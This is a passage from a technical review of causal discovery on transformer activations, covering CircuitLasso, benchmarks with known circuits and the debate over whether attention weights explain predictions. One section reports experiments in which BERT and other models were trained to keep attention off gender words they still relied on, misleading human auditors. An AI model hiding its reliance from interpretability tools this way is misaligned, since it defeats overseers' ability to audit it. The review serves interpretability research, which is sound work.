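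*Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning* (2020) proposes FCI-style graphs for explaining predictive models, but no published study appears to have run FCI on a transformer's heads, neurons or SAE features. *Characterization and Learning of Causal Graphs with Latent Confounders and Post-treatment Selection* (2025) presents an extension that uses interventions to resolve some of the circles. The extension also allows for selection after the cause has acted, as happens when an analyst keeps only prompts that the model answered correctly, but it still assumes faithfulness.

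Other methods try to reconstruct the hidden variable. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *A Versatile Causal Discovery Framework to Allow Causally-Related Hidden Variables*, use the rank of covariance matrices. Suppose four activations each equal r plus independent noise. The covariances of the first two with the last two are

[1 1]
[1 1]

This matrix has rank 1 because everything the two pairs share comes through one variable. Independence tests on the recorded activations would link all four, but the low rank shows that a hidden variable lies between them. If the first activation also affected the third with weight 0.3, the covariances would be

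[1.6 1]
[1.3 1]

and the rank would be 2.

The method assumes linear relations and rank faithfulness, meaning that no low rank arises by coincidence. It also needs enough "pure children", which are variables with no parents outside the hidden group. A single hidden variable needs at least two pure children and two other neighbours. A hidden group consisting of a whole 768-dimensional residual vector would need 769 of each if it did not break down into smaller groups. Pure children are hard to find in a transformer because later components also read everything written in between.

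In *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation*, Song, Sun and colleagues (2025) fit hidden concepts to a language model's activations at one layer. They treat each activation vector as a linear mixture of concepts, which depend on each other within a token and across tokens. Their guarantee requires independent noise and a density that is positive everywhere. It also requires the links between concepts to be sparse enough that no concept has a neighbour linked to all of that concept's other neighbours. The dense wiring graph does not satisfy this condition, though a graph of concepts might. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the model's real computation is nonlinear.

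*Linear Causal Representation Learning by Topological Ordering, Pruning, and Disentanglement* (2025) applies a related method to language models' representations of short stories. It looks for causal arrows from each story's background to its condition, and from both to its ending. These arrows describe the stories, not the network's computation.

Wang and Blei's deconfounder (2018) estimates a hidden variable shared by many recorded causes, then adjusts for the estimate. *Multiple Causes* (2019) shows that some of the causes can serve as proxies, or indirect measurements, of the hidden variable for estimating the effects of others. *The Blessings of Multiple Causes* (2019), a reply to critics, requires that no hidden variable affect both the outcome and only one of the causes. It also advises against using the method when the causes affect each other, which rules out activations from successive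 layers. Heads in a single layer are better candidates because they don't affect each other.

The conflict over recording arises even there. *Discussion of "The Blessings of Multiple Causes" by Wang and Blei* (2019) objects that overlap fails because the estimated hidden variable is a function of the recorded causes. Suppose 12 heads each carry r plus independent noise, and the analyst estimates r by averaging them. If each head affected B with the same weight β, their total effect would be 12β times that average. With Gaussian variables, no amount of data could distinguish this from an effect of r itself.

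An instrument is a variable that affects A, affects B only through A, and shares no hidden cause with B. Instruments are hard to find in a transformer because anything an earlier component writes to the residual stream for A to read is also available to B. No published work appears to use proxies or instruments on a transformer's activations.

### Does an L1 penalty give a conservative map?

Yin and colleagues, who call their regression method CircuitLasso, say that causal sufficiency holds only approximately because of the residual stream and SAE error. They describe the regression's residuals as "linearization error" and do not assume that these are independent of the predictors.

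Their defence rests on the Lasso's L1 penalty, which adds λ times the sum of the coefficients' absolute values to the squared error. They argue that the penalty filters out weak dependences, whether these come from omitted parents or from small real effects, and leaves a "useful and conservative map" of the strongest ones. This is reasonable as a description of dependences, but they also say that the map identifies which components influence which others. Two components can be strongly dependent without either influencing the other.

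In the original example, which has no arrow, the Lasso gives A a coefficient of (1 − λ/2)/2. At λ = 1, the false edge remains, with a coefficient of 0.25. Removing it requires raising λ to 2, which would also remove any real, unconfounded arrow weaker than 0.5 from a predictor with the same variance.

The penalty can even keep weak false edges while deleting a stronger true one. Suppose nine recorded activations each equal r plus independent noise, and none of them affects B. A tenth, C, is unrelated to r, has the same variance as the others and does affect B:

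B := r + 0.2C + v

| Predictor | True effect on B | Ordinary regression | Lasso with λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the nine readers of r | 0 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |

The Lasso drops a predictor when its covariance with the unexplained part of B is too small, whatever its coefficient would be in an ordinary regression. Before the fit, each of the nine has a covariance of 1 with B, while C has 0.4, below the cutoff of λ/2 = 0.5.

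CircuitLasso added few false edges on a benchmark of small transformers with known circuits, but that test used the components' own activations, so SAE error could not have affected the result.

In *Spectral Deconfounding via Perturbed Sparse Linear Models*, Ćevid, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2018) consider the ordinary Lasso inadequate when there are hidden common causes. They recommend first shrinking the largest patterns of variation that the predictors share, either by removing the first few principal components or by using their Trim transform, which caps every singular value of the data matrix at the median. In the example with ten predictors, the largest pattern is the average of the nine readers of r, so shrinking it weakens the false edges and leaves C almost unchanged.

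Ćevid and colleagues' guarantee for the Trim transform assumes a linear model with few true predictors, joint Gaussian variation, and hidden causes that each affect many predictors. A hidden topic that influences hundreds of recorded features might meet the last condition, but SAE error that correlates with only one recorded feature would not. In that case, they note, the bias in that feature's coefficient would be very large. Running CircuitLasso with and without the Trim transform would be an easy way to see how many edges depend on widely shared variation.

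### Checking for hidden causes

The simplest check for a hidden common cause is to record more activations and see which edges vanish. For an edge from A to B, the added activations should come from layers before A. The edge can also vanish when we record something between A and B, but that may only mean that A acts on B through it. The analyst should report how much of A's variance the added activations leave unexplained, since an edge that vanishes when almost none is left may be real. An edge that survives may still be due to a common cause that wasn't recorded.

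For SAE features, it makes sense to start by adding the main directions of the reconstruction error. Repeating the analysis with a larger SAE provides weaker evidence, because the larger SAE is likely to miss much of the same information.

*Self-Compatibility* (Faller, Vankadara et al., 2023) proposes running a discovery algorithm on different subsets of the variables and checking whether a single causal model could produce all the resulting graphs. If no model could, either an assumption is false or the samples are too small. In the original example, PC links A and B when run on those two variables alone, but not when r is included. The second graph implies that A and B share a cause that the first left out, so the first cannot be a complete causal graph.

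Passing this check is weaker evidence for a graph than failing it is against one. Faller and colleagues describe an algorithm that always passes because it links every pair of variables with both an arrow and a hidden common cause. A graph of a transformer that links nearly every pair of variables could pass for much the same reason.

The wiring graph allows another check. Two heads in the same layer cannot affect each other within a pass, so if they remain dependent given the recorded earlier activations, either something unrecorded affects both or the test has not fully adjusted for what was recorded. GPT-2 small has 792 such pairs. If the proposed edges between layers are no stronger than the dependences between heads in the same layer, hidden common causes could explain all of those edges.

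## Running causal discovery on activations and scoring the result

Several groups have run discovery methods on activations despite these problems. The resulting graphs are hard to judge because nobody knows the complete circuit of an ordinary language model. The most informative tests therefore use small transformers that researchers trained to contain a particular circuit.

### Transformers with known circuits

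*InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) provides 86 such models. Most begin as a short program, which a tool called Tracr compiles into a transformer. The compiled model follows the program exactly, but most of its weights and activations are zero, unlike in a transformer trained the usual way. Gupta and colleagues therefore train a second transformer by gradient descent to carry out the same steps in assigned heads and MLPs.

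The training has three goals. First, the transformer should answer correctly on ordinary inputs. Second, when researchers replace the value of a program step with its value from another input, and do the same with the activation of the component assigned to that step, the program and the transformer should give the same output. Third, swapping the activation of an unassigned component should leave the output unchanged. Without this third requirement, models can meet the other two while unassigned components still help compute the output.

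Gupta and colleagues trained the 16 main models until every swap gave the right output on the validation data, so the circuits are known, but only for this kind of swap. When they set activations to zero instead, some components outside the circuit also affected the output. They accept that the circuits may not be entirely correct, but note that many researchers consider zeroing unreliable.

### CircuitLasso's score

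Yin and colleagues tested CircuitLasso on the 16 main models and on a 17th that identifies indirect objects. For each model, they ran clean and corrupted prompts, averaged the activations over tokens, and pooled the results into one dataset. They sorted the activations in the order the model computes them, with attention before the MLP in each layer, and regressed each activation on all those from earlier locations, using the L1 penalty. A nonzero coefficient indicates an edge.

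They compared the resulting graphs with those from two methods based on patching. EAP (edge attribution patching) uses gradients to estimate how much patching each edge would change the output, which is faster than patching every edge separately. EAP-ig averages the gradients over several points between the clean and corrupted inputs. They scored each graph by its structural Hamming distance from the true graph, which is the number of edges to add, delete or reverse to make the two match.

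| Method | Mean distance, 17 tasks | Mean distance, 16 main models | True edges found, out of 53 | False edges | Seconds per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CircuitLasso | 3.16 | 2.35 | 22.7 | 7.0 | 16.3 |
| EAP-ig | 2.98 | 2.19 | 26.7 | 8.7 | 49.1 |
| EAP | 3.61 | 3.08 | 17.3 | 13.7 | 33.7 |
| Empty graph | – | 3.31 | 0 | 0 | – |

The edge counts are totals for the 16 main models, averaged over three trials. Yin and colleagues conclude that CircuitLasso is about as accurate as EAP-ig and three times as fast, and the figures support this. But the distances look small mainly because each circuit has only two to eight edges.

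The last row of the table gives the score of a method that always returns no edges. Its distance is the number of true edges, which averages 3.31. Since the order of computation rules out reversed edges, the distance for any of these methods is

true edges − true edges found + false edges

so a method beats the empty graph only when it finds more true edges than false ones. CircuitLasso makes 29% fewer errors than the empty graph, EAP-ig 34% fewer and EAP only 7% fewer.

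CircuitLasso beat the empty graph on 11 of the 16 models and tied with it on two. It did worse on model 13 (5 errors against 3), model 21 (11 against 8) and model 19 (3.33 against 3). But the error breakdown for model 19 lists three missed edges and no false ones, which would make that a tie as well. Nine of the models have two true edges, and CircuitLasso found one edge in seven of them and neither edge in the other two models. No method, including a slower nonlinear version of CircuitLasso, recovered the complete circuit in any of the 16 models.

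The indirect-object task has a large effect on the overall averages. If those averages are simple means over 17 tasks, CircuitLasso and EAP-ig must each have made about 16 errors on the indirect-object task, and EAP about 12. EAP, the weakest method on the main models, would then be the best of the three on this task.

### Missed edges and false edges

Most of CircuitLasso's errors are missed edges, and averaging over tokens may explain some of them. Suppose one component carries a random sequence of zeros and ones, and a later component counts how often neighbouring digits differ. The count is 3 for 0101 and 1 for 0011, although both sequences have the same average. Swapping the zeros and ones changes the average from a to 1 − a but doesn't change the count, so the two are uncorrelated over random sequences. A linear regression on averages would therefore miss this edge however many prompts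 it used. The penalty can also cause missed edges when two earlier components carry the same information, because the regression can drop one of them with little effect on the fit.

CircuitLasso returned false edges in only two models, 13 and 21. In those two it returned seven false edges and two true ones. EAP-ig has the same counts there even though it estimates the effects of interventions, so hidden common causes are an unlikely explanation for the false edges.

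Hidden common causes are unlikely to produce many false edges in this benchmark. Its inputs are random sequences, so they lack much of the correlation between words found in ordinary text. Gupta and colleagues also write that their training makes unassigned components constant over a task's inputs, and a constant cannot be a common cause. Strictly, the training requires only that these components not affect the output, so some could still vary. Even so, a low rate of false edges in these models is weak evidence that the rate would be low in GPT-2.

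An analyst could run a harder test on the same models by leaving out a circuit component that feeds two others and checking whether CircuitLasso then draws an edge between them. Because the circuit is known, the analyst could measure how often a missing common cause produces a false edge.

Gupta and colleagues score methods by the area under the ROC curve, the probability that a randomly chosen true edge ranks above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 however sparse the circuit is, and the score requires no cutoff. ACDC did significantly better than EAP and did not differ significantly from EAP-ig. They found that gradients in their models were very small, which may explain EAP's poor results. Beating EAP on this benchmark is therefore a modest achievement, and a comparison with ACDC would be more informative.

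### What the layer order settles

CircuitLasso takes the causal order from the architecture, which protects it from a known weakness of some discovery algorithms. Reisach and colleagues showed in 2021 that these algorithms could succeed on synthetic data because variances there tended to increase along the causal order, so sorting the variables by variance often worked just as well. Yin and colleagues rightly reply that this criticism does not apply to their method, which never has to infer the order.

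The layer order cannot rule out hidden common causes. A method that assumes there are none draws an edge from an earlier activation to a later one whenever it finds a dependence between them. The order guarantees that true edges point the right way, but it also gives a direction to edges that result only from confounding, which makes them look causal.

Dependences between activations are common. *Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models* (2026) uses regressions to predict one head's activations from those of other heads. For keys, the median share of variance explained was 57%. With the five best predictors for each head in Llama-3.1 8B, the mean was 76%. The candidate predictors came from the same layer or earlier ones, and heads in the same layer cannot affect each other.

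The layer order also applies only to the network's computation. In GPT-2 small, CircuitLasso linked a layer-8 feature for eating to a layer-9 feature for hunger and thirst. Yin and colleagues call this path "anti-causal" because people usually feel hungry before they eat. They describe another path, from hunger in layer 9 to eating in layer 10, as capturing a cause and its effect. Both paths run from an earlier layer to a later one, so both are equally possible in the network's computation, and neither is evidence about hunger itself.

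### Interventions inside the fitted equations

GPT-2 small has no known circuit for judging whether sentences are grammatical, so Yin and colleagues had to evaluate their SAE graph in other ways. They removed features from the running model and found that the features they had selected accounted for its behaviour about as well as those selected by SHIFT, an intervention-based method. This shows that the selected features matter, but does not test the edges between them. They tested the edges by setting coefficients to zero in their own regression equations. That shows which coefficients the regression depends on, but GPT-2 might behave quite differently.

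The last arrows in the graph lead to a human judgement of whether each sentence is acceptable, which GPT-2 was not computing. In the chosen version, the final layer's features predicted this judgement correctly for 72.8% of test sentences. The sparsest version, which put almost no weight on any feature, was still correct for 69.1%. The features at the root of the published graph therefore add little to the accuracy.

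Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz (2026), in *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning*, rely on the fitted equations for their main result. They ran 300 questions from each of three reasoning datasets through GPT-2 Medium, a 24-layer model, and averaged the layer-12 residual stream over tokens. An SAE then described each average using exactly 13 of 256 features. For each dataset, they took the 64 most frequently active features and found the weights W that minimise

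‖C − CW‖² + λ₁‖W‖₁ + λ₂h(W)

Here C has one row per question and one column per feature. The first two terms predict each feature from the others with an L1 penalty, much as CircuitLasso does. The third is a penalty on loops, which the method needs because features from one layer have no known order:

h(W) = tr(exp(W ∘ W)) − 64

W ∘ W is the matrix of squared weights, and h is zero exactly when the graph has no directed cycles. Meherab and colleagues attribute this penalty to DAGMA, an algorithm that turns the search for a graph without cycles into a continuous optimisation. But the formula above comes from an earlier algorithm, NOTEARS, and DAGMA uses a log-determinant instead.

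The fitted graphs have h between 0.0005 and 0.0006, which Meherab and colleagues treat as effectively zero. But two features that point at each other with weights of 0.15 are enough to give h = 0.0005. The researchers count any weight above 0.01 as a link when they score the graph, so the final graphs may contain loops.

A more basic problem is that all 64 features come from layer 12. The model computes its layer-12 state from earlier layers, so in a single pass no layer-12 feature can affect another. The correct graph of the network's computation would therefore have no arrows, but the fitted graphs have between 226 and 260. The dependences behind these arrows could come from earlier layers or from the SAE itself, since a feature can enter the SAE's list of 13 only if another drops out. The graphs might instead describe which topics occur together in the questions, but then nothing determines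 the direction of the arrows, and the criticism about sorting by variance applies.

Meherab and colleagues evaluate the graphs with a "Causal Fidelity Score". They set a feature to zero and use W to calculate how much the features it points to would change. This equals the feature's total activation multiplied by the average weight of its outgoing links. They take ratios of this change between 20 features with many outgoing links and 20 random ones, cap each ratio at 10, and average them. Choosing features by their links gives a score of 5.65, compared with 3.38 by variance, 2.48 by size of activation, and 1.03 at random.

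This test never runs GPT-2 with a changed activation. A false arrow raises the score as much as a true one, so the test could not have detected a hidden common cause. The comparison also favours the graph, because the same weights determine which features it selects and how influential those features appear.

Another difficulty is that many random features have no outgoing links, so their calculated effect is zero and the ratio automatically reaches its cap of 10. If this happened in half the comparisons, and the chosen and random features were equally influential in the other half, the score would still be 5.5. Meherab and colleagues call their score a lower bound because of the cap, but they also suggest that a cleaner version would sample only random features with outgoing links.

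### Steering groups of features

Other researchers have changed features in the running model. In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) build a graph for each prompt in Gemma 2 2B. They link two SAE features in adjacent layers if their activations correlate above 0.9 across the prompt's tokens. They then discard features that are active in too many contexts and treat each remaining connected group as a unit.

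This procedure never conditions on a third variable, so it will link two features that are active only on the word "China", whether or not one affects the other.

When Deng and colleagues switched off the China group and amplified the Nigeria group, the model answered "English" to a question about China's language. These swaps succeeded in 96% of cases for facts about countries, 75% for translations and 48% for changes to verbs. That is good evidence that the groups influence the answer, at least in the first two tasks. But the experiment changes every feature in a group at once, so it could succeed even if all the arrows within the group were false. To test one arrow, they would have had to change the feature it starts from and measure the feature it points to.

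In *Beyond the Black Box*, Kong, Xie and colleagues (2025) apply PC to SAE features from two image generators, Stable Diffusion 1.4 and Flux.1-Schnell, which gradually turn noise into a picture. They trained SAEs at an early, a middle and a late stage of this process, then used PC to connect features across the stages. One graph runs from a feature for a cat's whole face to one for the central face, and then to features for details such as the eyes and mouth. Their theory assumes faithfulness.

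Their theory also treats a high-level concept as an effect of its parts. Wheels and a frame determine whether something is a bicycle, and the parts become dependent because we only see pictures in which they fit together. The generator, however, settles the overall shape before the details. The arrow should therefore run from the eyes to the face in a graph of the theory's concepts, but from the face to the eyes in a graph of the generator's computation.

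When Kong and colleagues changed the face feature, the entire face changed, but when they changed the eye feature, only the eyes did. This fits the order in which the generator works, but it cannot support the arrows in their theory, since changing an effect should not affect its causes. In a larger experiment, they switched off the strongest feature at each stage and measured how much the picture changed using LPIPS, a measure of perceived difference. The scores were 0.220 for the early stage, 0.020 for the middle stage and 0.002 for the late stage. Early features evidently have wider effects, but this would be true whichever pairs of features PC had linked.

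### Graphs of stories

*Linear Causal Representation Learning by Topological Ordering, Pruning, and Disentanglement* looks for the structure of a text in a language model's hidden states. The researchers had GPT-4 and DeepSeek write news stories, fairy tales and plain texts, each with a background, a condition and an ending. They fed these to six other language models and recorded the last hidden states. Their algorithm, CREATOR, treats these states as linear mixtures of three hidden variables, which should correspond to the background, the condition and the ending.

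CREATOR first looks for a combination of activations that, in all three styles, is independent of what remains after subtracting its linear influence. Such a combination must be a variable with no parents. The algorithm removes that variable's influence and repeats the search to put the variables in order, then uses differences between the styles to delete unnecessary arrows. The guarantee requires linear relations, independent noise that is mostly non-Gaussian, the same graph in every style, and at least as many styles as hidden variables, so three styles is the minimum here.

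The researchers used common sense to decide the correct graph, in which each part affects every later part. CREATOR recovered 15 of the 18 arrows across the six models, including all three arrows in three of the models. An earlier algorithm, LiNGCReL, recovered eight.

This reference graph has an arrow between every pair of variables, so the test can't show whether CREATOR adds arrows between unconnected variables. A method that always connected every pair in story order would score 18 out of 18. The test also couldn't reveal a hidden common cause. If the instructions for a story shaped both its background and its ending, the resulting dependence could look like the expected arrow. Because language models wrote the stories, the researchers could have checked more directly by changing a background, asking the same model to write a new ending, and comparing the results. They call the study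 a proof of concept.

Song and colleagues, whose method also looks for hidden concepts, measured how well it recovered the known structure of synthetic data. This test can show that the method works when its assumptions hold. They also report interpretable patterns in real activations, but these patterns do not establish whether the assumptions hold there.

### The microprocessor as a precedent

An earlier test of such methods, from neuroscience, used a system with known wiring. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording simulated the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I computer, and analysed it as if it were a brain. They tried Granger causality, lesions and dimensionality reduction, among other methods (*Towards a Cognitive Computational Neuroscience of Auditory Phantom Perceptions*, 2020). The results looked much like published findings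 about brains, but no method explained how the processor worked.

Granger causality is the closest of these to CircuitLasso. It counts X as a cause of Y if past values of X improve predictions of Y beyond what past values of Y provide alone. Time order rules out arrows from later to earlier variables, as layer order does in a transformer. But if a shared signal reaches X before Y, X will help predict Y even when neither affects the other.

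Jonas and Kording wanted to understand how the processor works, which is a higher standard than getting the edges right, so their study does not show that methods like CircuitLasso must fail on transformers. The processor's full wiring diagram would have a structural Hamming distance of zero, but most readers still couldn't say what the chip does. Lesions, which are interventions, did not provide that understanding either.

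Researchers usually validate a method on data where they already know the answer. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) points out that this is difficult with a trained network, because knowing every weight does not give researchers a correct abstract description of what the network does. The paper proposes judging a method by whether further experiments confirm the understanding it produces.

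## Whether attention weights explain a model's output

Researchers have disagreed since 2019 about whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. Causal discovery has to infer which parts of a model affect which others. Attention weights look like a shortcut because the model already computes them, and each one seems to measure how much a word mattered. Developers often display them as a heatmap that shades the most heavily weighted words.

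Most of the early experiments used recurrent networks, not transformers. The usual choice, a bidirectional LSTM, reads a text in both directions and produces one vector per word, v₁ to vₙ, each of which can carry information from the whole text. A single attention layer gives the words weights α₁ to αₙ that add up to 1, and the model makes its prediction from the weighted average

o = α₁v₁ + … + αₙvₙ

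### Agreement with other measures of importance

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) argued that if attention weights explain predictions, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance. They compared attention weights with gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to a small change in a word's input, and with leave-one-out scores, which measure how much deleting a word changes the output. To compare the rankings, they used Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two measures rank the words identically and 0 when the rankings are unrelated.

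On movie reviews from IMDB, the average τ was 0.37 between attention and gradients and about 0.30 between attention and leave-one-out scores. A τ of 0.37 means the two measures put roughly two thirds of word pairs in the same order, compared with half by chance. Across all datasets, the averages for gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47. When Jain and Wallace replaced the LSTM with an encoder that processes each word separately, the IMDB average rose to about 0.65.

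They acknowledge that the many irrelevant words in a text add noise to τ. But noise would also have lowered τ for the simpler encoder, and gradients generally agreed better with leave-one-out scores than attention did with either. They also held the attention weights fixed when computing gradients, so the gradients would miss the effect of a word that mattered only by drawing attention away from other words. Leave-one-out scores do not have this limitation and gave similar results.

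### Different weights, same prediction

Jain and Wallace also asked whether different weights would have changed the prediction. They kept the word vectors fixed, shuffled each text's weights 100 times, and often found little change in the output, even when one word had originally received most of the weight. They then searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while changing a classifier's output by no more than 0.01. One negative review received the same score whether the attention was on "waste" or "was".

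"Attention is not Explanation" measured the difference between weightings by Jensen–Shannon divergence, which reaches its maximum of 0.69 when two weightings put no weight on the same words. For many texts, the search found weightings that came close to this maximum and barely changed the prediction. The main exception was hospital records that the model classified as showing diabetes. A few words probably determine that diagnosis, and moving attention away from them changed the prediction.

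Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but objected to this search. The search picked weights for each text separately, without showing that any trained model would produce them. Because an IMDB review has 179 words on average and the prediction is a single number, it is unsurprising that many weightings give the same prediction.

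They therefore trained complete models to match the original's predictions while attending to different words. On IMDB, one such model had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy) of 0.906, against 0.902 for the original, although its attention weights differed from the original's by 0.405 on average. This confirms that models can predict equally well with quite different attention weights. But for the same change in output, training could not shift attention as far as the text-by-text search had.

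Wiegreffe and Pinter also tested whether the tasks needed attention by giving every word the same weight. F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes task, but only from 0.964 to 0.960 on one set of news articles. They excluded the news datasets because, if equal weights work almost as well as learned ones, finding another weighting that works is weak evidence about attention in general.

Their best evidence for attention comes from giving the weights to a simpler model, which processes each word without its context and combines the words using whatever weights it receives. The table shows the simpler model's F1 scores.

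| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short reviews | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| LSTM trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights clearly pick out words that help predict the label. This is a fact about the texts and does not show that the LSTM relied on those words. The weights in the last row work poorly in another model, but their own LSTM made accurate predictions with them. It could do so because its vector at "was" can contain information about "waste".

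Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that whether attention weights explain a model's output depends on what the explanation is for. If it only has to be plausible, meaning that it gives people a sensible reason for the prediction, a second explanation does not discredit the first. If it has to be faithful, meaning that it matches what the model does, they agree that the alternative weightings are a problem. A causal graph of the network requires a faithful explanation, not just a plausible one.

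### Removing weights until the decision changes

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested the more modest claim that attention correctly ranks the vectors entering the attention layer. They trained classifiers with five or ten classes on questions from Yahoo Answers and on reviews from IMDB, Amazon and Yelp. They then set some weights to zero, rescaled the others to add up to 1, and checked whether the predicted class changed.

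Removing the item with the highest weight usually changed the output more than removing a random one. However, in recurrent models that attend to whole sentences, neither removal changed the predicted class for 84 to 90% of texts. Serrano and Smith then removed items one at a time until the class changed, ordering them by attention weight, by the gradient of the model's decision with respect to each weight, by the product of the two, or at random. In every model with an encoder, the gradient order needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the attention order did. In models without an encoder, the attention order did about as well as the gradient order or better.

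A little algebra helps to explain these results. Removing item j and rescaling the rest changes the weighted average by

αⱼ(o − vⱼ) / (1 − αⱼ)

The effect of removing an item therefore depends on both its weight and how far vⱼ is from the average. With one-dimensional vectors, removing an item with weight 0.5 that differs from the average by 0.1 changes the average by 0.1, while removing an item with weight 0.1 that differs by 9 changes it by 1. An LSTM can copy the same information into many vectors, and then removing any one of them has little effect. Consistent with this, the predicted class changed after fewer removals when the encoder could combine each word only with its close neighbours.

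### Models trained to hide what they use

In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) trained models to keep attention off words needed for the task. One task was to distinguish surgeons from other physicians using short biographies, in data where gender helped predict the answer. Another was to classify the sentiment of a movie review followed by an irrelevant sentence, while keeping attention off the entire review. The models included BERT, a transformer with 12 layers and 12 attention heads in each layer.

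| Task for BERT | Highest attention to forbidden words from any head, before and after | Accuracy before and after | Accuracy without those words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon or physician | 99.7%, under 0.001% | 97.2%, 97.1% | 95.0% |
| Gender from pronouns | 99.7%, under 0.001% | 100%, 99.9% | 72.8% |
| Sentiment of the review | 96.2%, under 0.01% | 90.8%, 90.7% | 50.4% |

BERT must have used the forbidden words to keep its accuracy on the last two tasks. Pruthi and colleagues also showed three people heatmaps from recurrent models and asked whether gender had influenced each prediction. The participants answered yes for 66% of predictions from the ordinary model and for none from the manipulated one, though both models relied on gender.

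The researchers found two ways the simpler models managed this. An LSTM can pass information from a pronoun to other words before the attention layer. When they set its attention to pronouns to zero, it still identified gender correctly over 99% of the time. A model with no encoder cannot move information this way, and its accuracy fell to about 50% in the same test. It had instead learned longer vectors for the pronouns, which made up for their tiny attention weights.

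These experiments show that an auditor cannot conclude from low attention to a word that a model does not rely on it. They do not show that ordinary training produces models whose attention weights conceal this reliance.

### The null-space argument

In a transformer, many different weightings can give exactly the same output. Suppose a head reads three tokens, and their values, after the head's final matrix, are the single numbers 1, 2 and 3. The weights (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) give an output of 2, and so do (0.4, 0.2, 0.4). The difference between the two weightings is a multiple of (1, −2, 1). Adding any multiple of this vector leaves both the output and the sum of the weights unchanged, since

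1 × 1 − 2 × 2 + 1 × 3 = 0  and  1 − 2 + 1 = 0

*On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) proves the general result that different attention weights can give the same head output when the text is long enough. A head's output is AT, where A is the matrix of attention weights and each row of T is one token's value after the final matrix. The values pass through a space with only d dimensions, where d is the head dimension, so the rank of T is at most d. If the text has n tokens and n is greater than d, a row of A can change in at least n − d independent directions without affecting the output. These directions span the left null space of T. Requiring the weights to add up to 1 removes at most one of them.

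The weights must also be positive. Softmax makes them all positive to begin with, so a small enough step in any of the remaining directions keeps them positive. Infinitely many sets of weights therefore give the same output whenever n is greater than d + 1.

The head dimension is 64 in both BERT-base and GPT-2 small, so the proof applies to texts of 66 tokens or more. In GPT-2, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the proof applies only from the 66th position onwards. The problem doesn't usually arise in the short prompts common in circuit research, unless some of their value vectors are linear combinations of others.

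Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, object that a head must also be able to produce the alternative weights. Its scores come from multiplying queries by keys, so the rank of the score matrix cannot exceed the dimension of the keys, which is also 64. For each movie review in a sample, they built 1,000 random alternatives, and every one required a score matrix of higher rank than the head could produce. The head might still be able to produce carefully chosen alternatives, however, and Bhardwaj and colleagues still conclude that attention weights may not be unique.

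This restriction matters if the question is which weights a head could have computed by itself, but an experimenter can set the weights to any values.

Brunner and colleagues suggest subtracting the part of each row of A that lies in the null space, and call the remainder effective attention. In BERT, effective attention correlated less with raw attention as texts got longer. Its weights can be negative, which makes them hard to read as shares. In *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, Naim and Asher (2024) propose efficient attention, a version whose weights still sum to 1. These weights can also be negative, although Naim and Asher argue that they never are. In the three-token example, raw weights of (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) give efficient weights of about (0.82, 0.33, −0.15).

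But Naim and Asher are right that non-identifiability does not make attention causally irrelevant. In the example, changing the weights from (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) to (0.1, 0.6, 0.3) raises the output from 2 to 2.2, although other changes to the weights leave it the same. A heatmap does not separate these two kinds of change, and neither would a covariance matrix computed from attention weights for independence tests.

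### Can anyone intervene on attention alone?

Grimsley, Mayfield and Bursten (2020), in *Why Attention is Not Explanation*, argue that attention weights cannot provide causal explanations. They start from the philosopher James Woodward's account, on which a causal explanation must tell us what would have happened if things had been different. This requires a surgical intervention, which changes one variable while holding the other relevant variables constant. Attention weights depend on all the earlier layers, so Grimsley and colleagues conclude that nobody can change attention surgically, and that the 2019 experiments did not.

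*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) summarises the argument that attention is by definition not explanation if explanation has to be causal, and does not dispute it.

The argument is mistaken about neural networks. An intervention replaces the assignment that normally sets a variable, so it does not matter how many earlier layers the variable depends on. Jain and Wallace replaced the attention weights and left every word vector as it was, so only the weighted average and the output could change. Those changes are the effect they wanted to measure.

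Grimsley and colleagues also describe a system in which D affects H only through intermediate variables. They say this relationship does not allow surgical intervention, because D cannot change H while the intermediate variables stay constant. But this only shows that D has no direct effect on H. Pushing the first domino in a row makes the last one fall, even though holding the middle ones still would prevent it. To measure the total effect, an experimenter sets D and lets the intermediate variables respond.

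There is a better objection to interventions on attention, which is that the weights add up to 1, so nobody can raise one without lowering another. Moving an amount δ of attention from token k to token j changes the head's output by

δ(vⱼ − vₖ)

The effect of "more attention to token j" is therefore undefined until we say which token loses attention. If the two tokens have the same value vector, moving attention between them changes nothing. Wiegreffe and Pinter also raise a legitimate concern that detaching the weights from the rest of the model degrades the model. Later components may respond unusually to an average that no real text would have produced. The measured effect is then a less reliable guide to ordinary runs, but it is still causal.

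### From one attention layer to a transformer

The 2019 results on recurrent networks apply only partly to transformers. In those networks, the classifier received all its information about the text through one weighted average. In a transformer, the residual stream also carries each token's vector around the attention layer, and information can travel from a word to the final position through many heads, either directly or through other positions. A low weight in one head is therefore even weaker evidence than in a recurrent network that a word did not affect the output.

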